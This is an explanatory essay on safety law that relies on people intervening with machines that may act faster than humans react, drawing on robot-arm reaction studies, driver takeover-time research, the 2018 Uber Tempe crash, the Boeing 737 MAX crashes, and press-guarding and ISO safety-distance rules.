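# Safety law that relies on human intervention, applied to AI-controlled machinery faster than human reaction

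## Where does safety law rely on a person to intervene?

Safety law for machinery and road traffic often relies on a person to notice danger and stop a machine before it hurts anyone. The machine may be a factory robot, a car or a driverless warehouse truck, and the person may be its operator, its driver or a bystander. Artificial intelligence (AI) now controls more of these machines, and some of them can injure a person before anyone can react. In those cases, a rule that depends on human intervention protects people less than it appears to.

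### A robot arm and a stop button

A technician programming an industrial robot arm usually stands within its reach and holds a portable control box called a teach pendant. The pendant has an emergency stop, a control that a person operates to avert actual or impending danger. The technician might need it if the arm comes forward when they press the key that should raise it. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) describes how Sugimoto and colleagues staged this situation with test subjects in 1984. On average, the subjects pressed stop 0.53 seconds after the arm began to move. A slow reaction, two standard deviations above the average, took 1.42 seconds.

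Whether the technician gets hurt depends on the available time and the response time. *Available time* is the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the harm. Here it is the distance between the arm and the technician divided by the arm's speed. *Response time* is the time a person needs to notice, decide and act, plus the time the machine then needs to stop. Helander and colleagues split the human part into perceiving the movement, deciding whether it is dangerous and moving the hand to the button. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) found that the hand movement alone took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average, depending on the button's size and position. The robot maker Epson publishes stopping times and distances for its arms in *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*, and they vary with speed, load and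 how far the arm extends.

Intervention can prevent the harm only if

perception + decision + hand movement + stopping < distance ÷ speed

or, in short, only if response time is shorter than available time. At 14 centimetres per second, the speed limit that a Japanese safety association drew from the 1984 experiment, an arm that starts 20 centimetres from the technician's face arrives after about 1.43 seconds. The slow reaction of 1.42 seconds just fits, provided the arm halts at once, which no real arm does. At 25 centimetres per second, the limit in the American robot standard of the time, the arm arrives after 0.8 seconds. The average subject would still press the button in time and the slow one would not.

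Meeting the condition does not guarantee safety, because the technician may see the movement and wrongly judge it harmless. Helander and colleagues count this mistake as a separate cause of injury, and they expect it to be more likely where workers feel pressure to "keep the line moving". A faster human reaction does not always help either. For one robot arm, *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) puts the worst-case time to collision at 0.086 seconds and the time to stop by cutting the power at 0.4 seconds. Even an operator who reacted instantly could not prevent that collision by cutting the power. The system in the paper instead commands the arm to hold its position, which takes less time than waiting for the power to drain away.

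A person can sometimes intervene in time. At a dance workshop in February 2024, which *Somatic Safety* (2025) transcribes second by second, an operator watched a robot arm with her hand poised over a red button. The arm turned towards a dancer's legs, and about two seconds later, as it neared the dancer's thigh, the operator pressed the button and the arm froze. She had no other task, and the arm had been moving strangely for some time. At Tesla's factory in Austin, according to a report from The Information relayed by Fortune (2023), a colleague freed an engineer from a robot's grip by hitting the emergency stop, but the robot had already pinned the engineer and drawn blood.

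### Safeguard, design measure, yardstick

Legal rules put human reaction to three different uses, and a rule that works for one of them can fail for another.

The person may be a safeguard, someone whose action has to prevent the harm. One example is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 from 20 January 2027. Before a machine starts, the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent the start while somebody is there. Where neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal, and the people exposed must have time to leave or to prevent the start, though the regulation does not specify how much.

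Designers can also use human speed to set safety distances. An operator who starts a press by pushing buttons could then reach towards the closing tool, so the designer places the buttons far enough away that the hand cannot arrive before the danger has passed. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 16 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The distance protects the operator even if nobody notices the danger. It has to be long enough for a fast person, whereas a stop button has to work for a slow one. *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators* (Jensen and Stobbe, 2016) found that many of its subjects' hand movements exceeded 1.6 metres per second. The study tested only nine students, but earlier government studies had found the same.

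Finally, courts may use human reaction to judge fault. After an injury, a court can compare what a driver or operator did with what a careful person would have done in the same position. The level of caution expected of that careful person is called the standard of care. The outcome can depend on when the comparison starts, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows. In March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's developmental driving system killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. The operator behind the wheel had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, with the car travelling at 39 miles per hour. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) identified her failure to monitor the road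 as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing one.

The NTSB is not a court, so its findings do not settle who is liable, but its reasoning is close to what a negligence claim would require. The operator had almost no chance of preventing the harm once she looked up, but available time starts with the first detectable sign of danger, whether or not anyone is looking. She is therefore compared with an attentive operator who had watched the road all along, which means a person can be at fault for harm that nobody could have prevented in the last second.

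### The order of protective measures

Machine safety law ranks these forms of protection. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must first eliminate hazards or, where that is impossible, minimise risks through safe design. It must then take protective measures against the risks that remain. Only then may it turn to informing users about any risks still left and any training or protective equipment they need. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety (ISO, 2010), follows the same strategy, and a draft revision, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2025), also covers safe design, safeguarding and information for users.

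For the robot arm, safe design could mean a motor too slow or too weak to injure anyone. Protective measures are either guards, which are physical barriers such as fences, or protective devices, such as light curtains, which automatically stop the machine or prevent it from starting. Signs, training and instructions come last. The Regulation allows an emergency stop only as a backup to other safeguards, never as a substitute. NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, gave similar advice in the early years of robotics, after a robot crushed a worker against a steel pole. It recommended barriers with gates that stop the robot when someone opens them, and sensors or light curtains as a second layer of protection.

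Putting fences and light curtains before warnings makes sense because a warning works only if someone understands it and still has time to act on it. A fence protects someone who is tired, distracted or facing the other way, and a light curtain works without anyone having to notice or decide anything.

People still have to go behind the fence, and there the law relies on their attention. Collins reported that relatively few robot injuries happen in normal operation, and that the risk is greatest when people program, maintain or adjust a robot within its reach. A death in March 2018 fits that pattern. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, a worker adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell and asked the operator to restart the robots so that he could watch. The first two cycles passed without incident, but during the third he moved into one robot's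 area and it came down on his head. An operator was running the equipment, but an operator is a weak safeguard for a colleague who steps under a moving arm.

A protective device can leave the same gap. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, from the US public health agency CDC, describes a driverless warehouse vehicle that had stopped with something caught on its raised forks. Investigators believe that a worker removed the object without first setting the emergency stop. The worker was probably under the forks and outside the path of the vehicle's sensor. Once the object was gone, the vehicle resumed work and the forks came down. The emergency stop could have saved the worker only if somebody had pressed it before there was any sign of danger.

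### Which rules bind, and how firmly

Rules about human intervention vary widely in legal force. A statute is passed by a legislature and binds everyone it covers. In the United States, a regulation is a rule that an agency issues under powers given to it by statute. In the European Union, a regulation is legislation that applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive needs national laws to carry it out. The requirements in the Machinery Regulation are mandatory, but where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet their objectives, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

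Technical standards come from bodies such as ISO, the international standards organisation, and are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the EU, a European technical standard becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect once the Official Journal has published its reference. A machine that follows the standard is then presumed to conform with EU law, but only with the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose another solution but must then show by other means that the machine meets the law.

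The Regulation requires that people "have time" to get out, but leaves speeds, distances and stopping times to standards, which can disagree. In the 1980s, American and international standards limited a robot arm to 25 centimetres per second during programming, while Japanese guidance set the limit at 14. Helander and colleagues called the higher figure "clearly arbitrary" because only the Japanese one seemed to be based on an experiment with people.

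A court judgment decides a particular dispute, usually after someone has been hurt. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, the reasoning of higher courts also binds lower courts in later cases. Elsewhere its influence is generally less formal. Judges may treat compliance with a technical standard as evidence of care, but compliance does not normally settle whether someone was negligent.

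### What AI adds to fast machines

Fast machines are much older than AI. Industrial robots have worked in the United States since 1961 (CDC, 1985), and engineers were calculating whether a person could press a button in time to stop a robot arm when robots still repeated fixed programs. Machines now choose their movements differently and work in different places. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines physical AI as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. In the preamble to the Machinery Regulation, the European Union describes machinery that depends less on operators and can learn new actions, and it expects machines to work in unstructured places such as construction sites.

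Learned behaviour is harder to predict, so a person takes longer to respond to it. In their experiment, Helander and colleagues told subjects to press stop if the arm moved past an expected target, so the subjects knew that any movement beyond it was wrong. When a robot plans its own path, an unusual movement may be a fault or a sensible detour. The person watching has to either wait to find out which it is or repeatedly stop the machine unnecessarily. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, go further and argue that direct supervision becomes impossible because autonomous systems act faster than people react and are so hard to understand. This is too strong as a general claim, because a slow delivery robot can leave a bystander plenty of time to react, however obscure its software. Whether supervision works has to be judged separately for each machine.

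The loss of the fence may matter more. *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports that in March 2026 restaurant staff had to restrain a humanoid robot that was performing among diners and breaking dishes. The entry treats the case as a malfunction or a failure to control an AI system. The restaurant disputed this. eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* reports the restaurant's explanation that the movements were preprogrammed and that the robot had come too close to a table at a guest's request. If that is right, the incident is poor evidence of unpredictable AI, but it still shows that in open spaces a robot can get very close to people, and that the people who must intervene may have no training for it, since the three employees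 did not seem to know how to switch the robot off.

AI also takes over decisions that used to be the operator's. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses the example of parking. A driver who parks by hand checks and corrects the car every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With automatic parking, the driver picks the space and starts the manoeuvre. The driver can still pause the car if a group of small children approaches, because they are visible well before they reach it. But Herrmann cites EU guidelines which suggest that intervening in every decision cycle may be neither possible nor desirable.

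Problems arise when a machine hands a decision back to a person at the last moment. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software suppressed planned braking for one second, a feature meant to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. During that second it alerted the operator and handed back control, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. She began to brake after the car had hit the pedestrian.

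## How long do people need to intervene, and how long do machines give them?

To tell whether the Uber operator in Tempe was slow or the car left her too little time, we have to compare how many seconds a person needs to intervene with how many she had. Psychologists have timed people's reactions for decades, mostly those of drivers. The time a machine leaves for intervention depends mainly on its speed and its distance from the person, and much less on how fast its computer runs.

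### From the signal to the first movement

A driver who takes back control from an automated car has to notice the signal, work out what it means, choose a response, put hands and feet back on the controls, and then steer or brake. The signal may be a hazard on the road or a takeover request, which is the car's call to resume driving. Researchers can time several points in this process, such as when the driver's eyes reach the road or hands reach the wheel. Most report the takeover time, which runs from the signal to the driver's first steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in all. Nearly all the experiments took place in driving simulators, and only five used a real car.

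People are fastest when they expect a signal and know what to do about it. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, drivers took 0.87 seconds on average to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. Sugimoto's subjects, who only had to press stop when a robot arm moved the wrong way, took 0.53 seconds.

Taking over a car in traffic is harder. The 129 experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down for 60 seconds, so the drivers had no reason to hurry.

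None of these figures includes the time that the car then needs to slow down or swerve.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which isolates the effect of a single factor.

| Difference between the two conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Driver holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand, not alert and free of other tasks | +1.19 s |
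| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Driver looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request given, not just a visible hazard | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, not the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible request, not a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and audible requests rest on five experiments or fewer each, so they are less certain than the rest.

Holding a phone delays a driver's response so much partly because the arms have to move back to the wheel. In a separate experiment, Zhang and other co-authors found that this movement took longer than perceiving and understanding the signal, especially when the arms had far to move. A technician with a teach pendant has a much shorter distance to reach.

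Drivers who have more time to respond use more of it, for instance to check the mirrors or adjust their posture, so they may be able to respond faster than their average in a relaxed experiment suggests. A short average does not prove that drivers responded safely, because several experiments found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on takeover time when they compared age groups within experiments, although older people are slower in simple reaction tests. They suggest that older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait.

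Practice shortened takeover times considerably, so the averages are shorter than they would be in everyday driving. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. A driver who has to take over once a year is more like someone doing it for the first time.

### Why the average is a poor yardstick

A rule that allows only the average response time gives too little time to everyone slower than average. Most people's response times are fairly short, but a few people take far longer. In 14 of the experiments, Zhang and colleagues could compare the average with the median, the time that half the participants beat. The average was about 12% higher because the slowest participants raised it.

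That ratio allows a rough estimate of how long the slowest people take. If individual times follow a log-normal curve, a common model for response times, about 40% of people are slower than the average, one in twenty takes at least about twice the average, and one in a hundred takes at least 2.7 times the average. With an average of 2.72 seconds, those last two groups would need at least 5.4 and 7.4 seconds. The robot experiment had a similar spread, since its slow reaction of 1.42 seconds was also about 2.7 times the average.

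The real tail of response times is probably longer, partly because the reported averages leave out participants who never responded. Simulators carry no physical danger, which may make people slower to act, but few experiments involved drowsy or drunk drivers. Zhang and colleagues note that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and they decline to derive a safe warning time from their data. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, similarly cautioned engineers that collisions are outliers and that individuals can take much longer than the averages.

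Some earlier reviews did give a figure. One, covering 11 studies, concluded that anything under seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another, covering 17, concluded that ten seconds was adequate. Traffic laws that prescribe a takeover period also have to set a figure, and the shorter the period, the more drivers will not have enough time. Even a period long enough for 99 drivers in 100 would be too short 1,000 times a year in a fleet whose cars issue 100,000 takeover requests a year.

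### Watching a machine that rarely fails

All these times are for a person who is ready to respond, which is less likely when that person is supervising a reliable machine. In 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

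People also over-trust automation. In its report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB reviewed research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, and concluded that people are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures. They are less likely to catch a failure when the system seldom fails. Making a machine more reliable may therefore make its supervisor less likely to catch the failures that remain. The total risk can still fall, but less of the protection comes from the supervisor.

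People can also trust a machine they have just seen malfunction. In a 2016 experiment cited in Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a robot that had malfunctioned earlier guided people through a simulated fire, and every participant followed it instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. The participants were untrained bystanders in an unfamiliar emergency, so the result applies more directly to a warehouse visitor than to a trained operator.

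Even trained people can be slow to intervene. When the automatic throttle of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 malfunctioned in 2021, the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes, according to Htin. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they knew too little about the aircraft's condition to recover it from a dive. They had to work out what was wrong before they could choose a remedy, and a simple reaction test does not measure the time this takes. Drivers have a milder form of the same problem when they look up into moving traffic. Takeover requests that indicated where the hazard was did not shorten takeover times in the experiments, but Zhang and colleagues think they may still help drivers respond better.

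The Uber operator's behaviour is one example of how people can supervise a machine on an ordinary shift. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the evening of the crash the car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest downward glance lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes before the crash.

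The vigilance decrement only partly explains the Uber operator's distraction, which Htin treats as an example of it. The NTSB found that her phone was already streaming a television show before the car reached a public road, so her attention had not simply faded during the drive. But Uber also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it checked the cabin videos only infrequently. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

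### How fast is a fast machine?

Computers are much faster than people, but people can still intervene in some of the machines that computers control, because a machine's control loop, its decisions and its moving parts can run at different speeds.

The control loop is the cycle in which a controller reads its sensors and adjusts its motors. In an industrial robot, the loop that regulates the motors typically repeats about every millisecond, and the software that sends it new positions may do so every 2 to 10 milliseconds. An automated car typically updates its planned path around ten times a second. A large AI model that chooses a robot's next action may do so only a few times a second, while a simpler and faster controller carries out the movement between choices.

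A short cycle does not guarantee a quick decision. The Uber car's log appears to have a data point about every tenth of a second. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software went through dozens more cycles before it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact.

For the person in the way, what counts is how fast the machine physically arrives. Take a robot arm that moves at 2 metres per second and starts half a metre from a worker:

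available time = 0.5 m ÷ 2 m/s = 0.25 s

By the time the average subject in the robot experiment pressed stop, this arm would have travelled 1.06 metres, more than twice the distance to the worker. Based on Collins's measurements, the hand movement alone would take 44% to 68% of the available time.

Halving the arm's speed doubles the time the worker has to react. Slowing the processor would not help, because the arm would still arrive after a quarter of a second, whether the controller completed 250 one-millisecond cycles in that time or ran at half the speed and completed 125. To protect a slow worker who presses stop after 1.42 seconds, when the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to halt, an arm half a metre away may move at no more than about 0.27 metres per second, less than a seventh of its original speed.

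A fast processor can indirectly reduce the time people have to intervene. An arm that replans its path every few milliseconds can turn towards a worker without warning, so the time to intervene starts only when the arm turns. A fast controller can also protect the worker, because it can stop the arm sooner than any person could.

A car needs far more room. At 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before the car begins to slow:

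30 m/s × 1.5 s = 45 m

If the car then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 64 metres and 4.3 seconds to stop, for a total of 109 metres. With the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, the total is about 146 metres, and for the slowest one in twenty it would be at least 225 metres.

For a braking car, comparing distances is better than comparing times. The condition that response time must be shorter than available time includes the whole stopping time in the response time, but a car that slows down steadily covers only half the distance while braking that it would have covered at full speed in the same time. A driver who fails this condition may therefore still stop in time.

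How early a car can warn its driver depends on how far ahead it can detect the problem. The Uber car's laser sensor had a range of just over 100 metres, and its long-range radar reached 180 metres. At 30 metres per second, a car with the same radar would detect a stationary obstacle six seconds away at best, and a ten-second warning would require a range of 300 metres. Uber tested in Tempe at no more than 45 miles per hour, or about 20 metres per second, and at that speed a car takes nine seconds to cover 180 metres. Predictable events, such as the end of the mapped route, are easier to warn about. Uber's system sounded an early alert in that case, but when a sensor failed suddenly, it sounded the alert only as it switched itself off. Zhang and colleagues prefer extending the warning time, through longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles, to refining the alert.

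### Tempe, second by second

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the Tempe crash from the car's data and its cabin video.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other"; no conflict predicted | Looking down |
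| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle; still no conflict predicted | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Begins to steer left |
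| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The software discarded the object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that something was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

The alert came after the system had suppressed braking for one second, not during that second as IEEE Spectrum reported. It left the operator 0.2 seconds, too little time for the warning to be of any use. The fastest average takeover time in any of the 129 experiments was 0.69 seconds, and she had taken three seconds to respond to a different alert about 19 minutes earlier.

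She began to steer about one second after she looked up, faster than the average driver in most of the takeover experiments. The critical delay was in the five seconds before she looked up.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to respond, depending on when she noticed the pedestrian. The car was leaving a curve when it first detected the pedestrian, and drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane, so the NTSB also counted from the end of the curve, 3.9 seconds and about 243 feet before the impact. It then subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop completely.

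The lower figure, 1.9 seconds, is cautious because the NTSB subtracted braking time rather than braking distance. Braking as hard as the road allowed, the car would have stopped in roughly 70 feet, which leaves about 2.6 seconds from the end of the curve. In experiments with cars that require the driver to keep watching the road, the average takeover time was 2.14 seconds. On the rough log-normal estimate used above, about a quarter of such drivers would still have been too slow to stop short of the pedestrian, though many of them would have hit her at a lower speed. Uber's operators were supposed to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which should have made them quicker. The NTSB seems right to conclude that an attentive operator would "likely", but not certainly, have had enough time.

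Automatic braking could have made better use of the time. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun to brake 1.4 seconds before it. Without any reaction from the driver, the simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 variations and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation was the manufacturer's own and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, also ran a physical test, in which the car either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

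Uber and Volvo had a technical reason for the switch-off, since the radars of their two systems could interfere with each other. The switch-off also broke no federal safety standard, because none required either function. Uber could therefore legally replace a device that could act within 1.4 seconds with a person who probably could not act that fast. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the crew from two people to one. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's braking active and installed cameras that raise an alarm when the driver looks away for several seconds.

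### Who answered for the Tempe crash

The criminal case depended partly on how much time the operator had. The NTSB found that she would have had a clear line of sight for at least 5.6 seconds. Video from the car shows the pedestrian only about two seconds before the impact, but the camera made the street look darker than it was. When police repeated the approach at night with an officer standing in for the pedestrian, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away.

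Sheila Polk, the county attorney who first reviewed the case, wrote in a March 2019 letter that the video probably did not show the events accurately. She asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", and when (Polk, 2019). In the same letter, she found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part, but gave no reasons. Uber had already settled with the family of the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg (Fortune, 2019).

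The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced a charge of negligent homicide from September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023) reports that her lawyer told the hearing Uber shared the blame, because putting her in the car without a second employee made a crash only a matter of time. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at, saying it was a work messaging program and that the television show was playing on another phone.

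The Arizona State Law Journal raises the question of whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody can, but an attentive operator would have had seconds to respond. It is harder to say whether Uber could reasonably expect one person to stay attentive through dozens of uneventful laps. The operator pleaded guilty, so the court did not have to decide that question.

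The NTSB made recommendations to regulators as well as Uber. It asked the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, to require a safety report from every company that tests automated vehicles on public roads, and to check whether the company adequately monitors its operators' attention. It said Arizona should make companies submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before they receive a testing permit. The NTSB has no power to enforce these recommendations.

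### The Boeing 737 MAX and the seconds assumed for pilots

In Tempe, Uber relied on a person to react without working out whether they would do so in time. Aircraft manufacturers do work this out. To get a regulator to certify a design as safe to fly, they assess what happens when a system fails, and they may count on the pilots to respond. If they assume the pilots will respond faster than they really would, a dangerous failure will look manageable.

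Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. A plane flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, flight control software that pushed the plane's nose down when the sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS followed fixed rules and contained no AI.

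US certification guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a failure within about four seconds. A US House committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The slowest responses in the takeover experiments suggest that ten seconds is not unusual for a fault that someone must first diagnose, but in this case it was long enough to make a controllable failure fatal.

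The preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators gives the times for the second crash. MCAS first pushed the nose down about 75 seconds after the faulty sensor readings began, and kept pushing for nine seconds. Three seconds after it stopped, the crew began to counter it with the electric switches on the control column. Five seconds after they let go, MCAS pushed again. About 35 seconds after the first push, the first officer called for the crew to cut the power to the system, as Boeing's procedure required, and they did. But the aircraft was flying very fast with its nose heavily trimmed down, and the crew could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force on the tail. About three minutes and ten seconds after the first push, the electric switches were working again, and the crew used them briefly. MCAS pushed once more, and the recording ended some 20 seconds later.

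The crew had minutes before the impact, but a correct response would have been easy for a much shorter time, because each push made the next step harder. The time available to intervene is therefore hard to measure when a machine repeats a dangerous action, since the harm becomes unavoidable well before it occurs. But a different crew did intervene successfully on the same aircraft the evening before the Lion Air crash. They met the same fault, cut the power to the system and landed safely.

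The pilots also had to find the fault among several alarms. From take-off, the bad sensor reading had set off a warning that the aircraft was about to stall and caused disagreements in the speed and altitude displays. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how such combinations affect pilots and how Boeing's assessment assumed pilots would respond. The agency also criticised guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which it said allowed manufacturers to assume a response without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman at the time, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

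The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. According to Aerospace America, they called for manufacturers to test how the average pilot responds when a failure triggers all its possible alerts at once, which Boeing had not done for MCAS. HeraldNet reported a related suggestion that ordinary airline pilots take part in such tests alongside highly experienced test pilots. Both changes would make assumptions about pilot responses more realistic. But like any rule built on an average, a design that suits the average pilot can leave slower pilots too little time to respond.

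Congress responded to the problem in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directs the FAA to make rules requiring a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved airliner to assess how failures affect the whole aircraft, using "realistic pilot response times". Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. Separately, the US Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA's evaluators over MCAS, under an agreement that deferred prosecution and cost the company more than $2.5 billion. A federal judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the department's request.

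The Act does not set a realistic pilot response time in seconds. That time depends on the fault, the alarms that accompany it and how slow a pilot the design must allow for, so the FAA and the manufacturer still have to determine it for each system, using evidence from people who do not know what is about to fail.

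## How do machine-guarding rules protect people who cannot react in time?

Machine-guarding rules mostly avoid estimating how fast a person reacts. For fast hazards, they require a barrier, or a device that stops the machine before a hand or body can reach the danger. The designer then needs to know how fast people move and how long the machine takes to stop. The main exception is work within a robot's reach, where the rules rely on the person to react, so they require the robot to move slowly enough to give the person time.

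### The power press

A mechanical power press drives a heavy slide down onto a die to cut or shape metal, often in a fraction of a second. An operator whose hand is under the slide has little chance of pulling it out in time. The United States has had a voluntary safety standard for these presses since 1922, according to Rockford Systems' *Mechanical Power Press Safety*. In the early 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, turned a version of that standard into a binding regulation, which has hardly changed since.

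The current eCFR text of 29 CFR 1910.217, *Mechanical power presses*, makes the employer responsible for a guard or a protective device on every operation. One such device, the pull-out, is attached to the operator's hands, and the descending slide pulls them back. A light curtain stops the slide when a hand enters its field, and a two-hand control stops it when either hand leaves its button. Presses that can stop mid-stroke also need a red stop control, but it does not count as one of the required safeguards.

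For light curtains and two-hand controls, the regulation sets a minimum distance from the danger:

safety distance = 63 inches per second × stopping time

The figure of 63 inches per second (1.6 metres per second) is an assumed hand speed. A press that stops in 0.2 seconds therefore needs a safety distance of 12.6 inches (32 centimetres), so that a hand crossing the light curtain at that speed arrives just as the slide comes to rest. Many of the hands that Jensen and Stobbe measured were faster. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers the 32 centimetres in 0.16 seconds and arrives while the slide is still moving.

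The distance also becomes too short if the brake wears and the press takes longer to stop. If the stopping time grows from 0.2 to 0.25 seconds, the required distance rises to 15.75 inches. Where operators put their hands into the die area and rely on a light curtain or two-hand control, the employer must therefore install a brake monitor. The monitor checks every stroke and blocks the next one if the press stops too slowly for the distance in use. If the control system develops a fault, the normal stop must still work, but the press must not be able to make another stroke until someone has repaired the fault.

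Some presses cannot stop mid-stroke because their clutch stays engaged for a full revolution. The regulation forbids light curtains on these machines, since a curtain could detect a hand but not stop the slide. Employers can instead use a two-hand trip, which starts the stroke only when the operator presses two buttons together. The buttons must be far enough from the die that it closes before a hand can reach it. For a clutch with a single engaging point, the calculation allows one and a half revolutions for the die to close. If a revolution takes half a second, that is 0.75 seconds, and the buttons must be more than 47 inches away.

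### Hands, arms and walking people

The international counterpart of the press formula is in ISO 13855, a voluntary standard whose current edition dates from November 2024. It covers a wide range of machines, and ISO applies it to laser scanners, pressure-sensitive floors and interlocked gates as well as to light curtains and two-hand controls. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the basic formula:

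S = K × T + D + Z

S is the separation distance between the safeguard and the hazard. K is the speed at which a person approaches, 2.0 metres per second for hands and arms and 1.6 for walking. T is the time from when the sensor triggers until the machine is safe. A designer who measures T takes the longest of ten measurements. D (D<sub>DS</sub> in the standard) is how far part of the body can get through or past the safeguard before triggering it, such as fingertips between the beams of a light curtain. Z covers further allowances, such as those for measurement error and fading brakes.

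For a press that stops in 0.2 seconds, K × T is 40 centimetres before the allowances are added, a quarter more than under the US regulation. If the higher hand speed gives a distance above 50 centimetres, the designer may recalculate with 1.6 metres per second, but must keep the distance at 50 centimetres or more.

The formula has no term for a person's reaction. It assumes the person keeps walking or reaching towards the machine until it stops. However, ISO excludes people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, and children under 14. These exclusions matter far more in a restaurant or shop than behind a factory gate.

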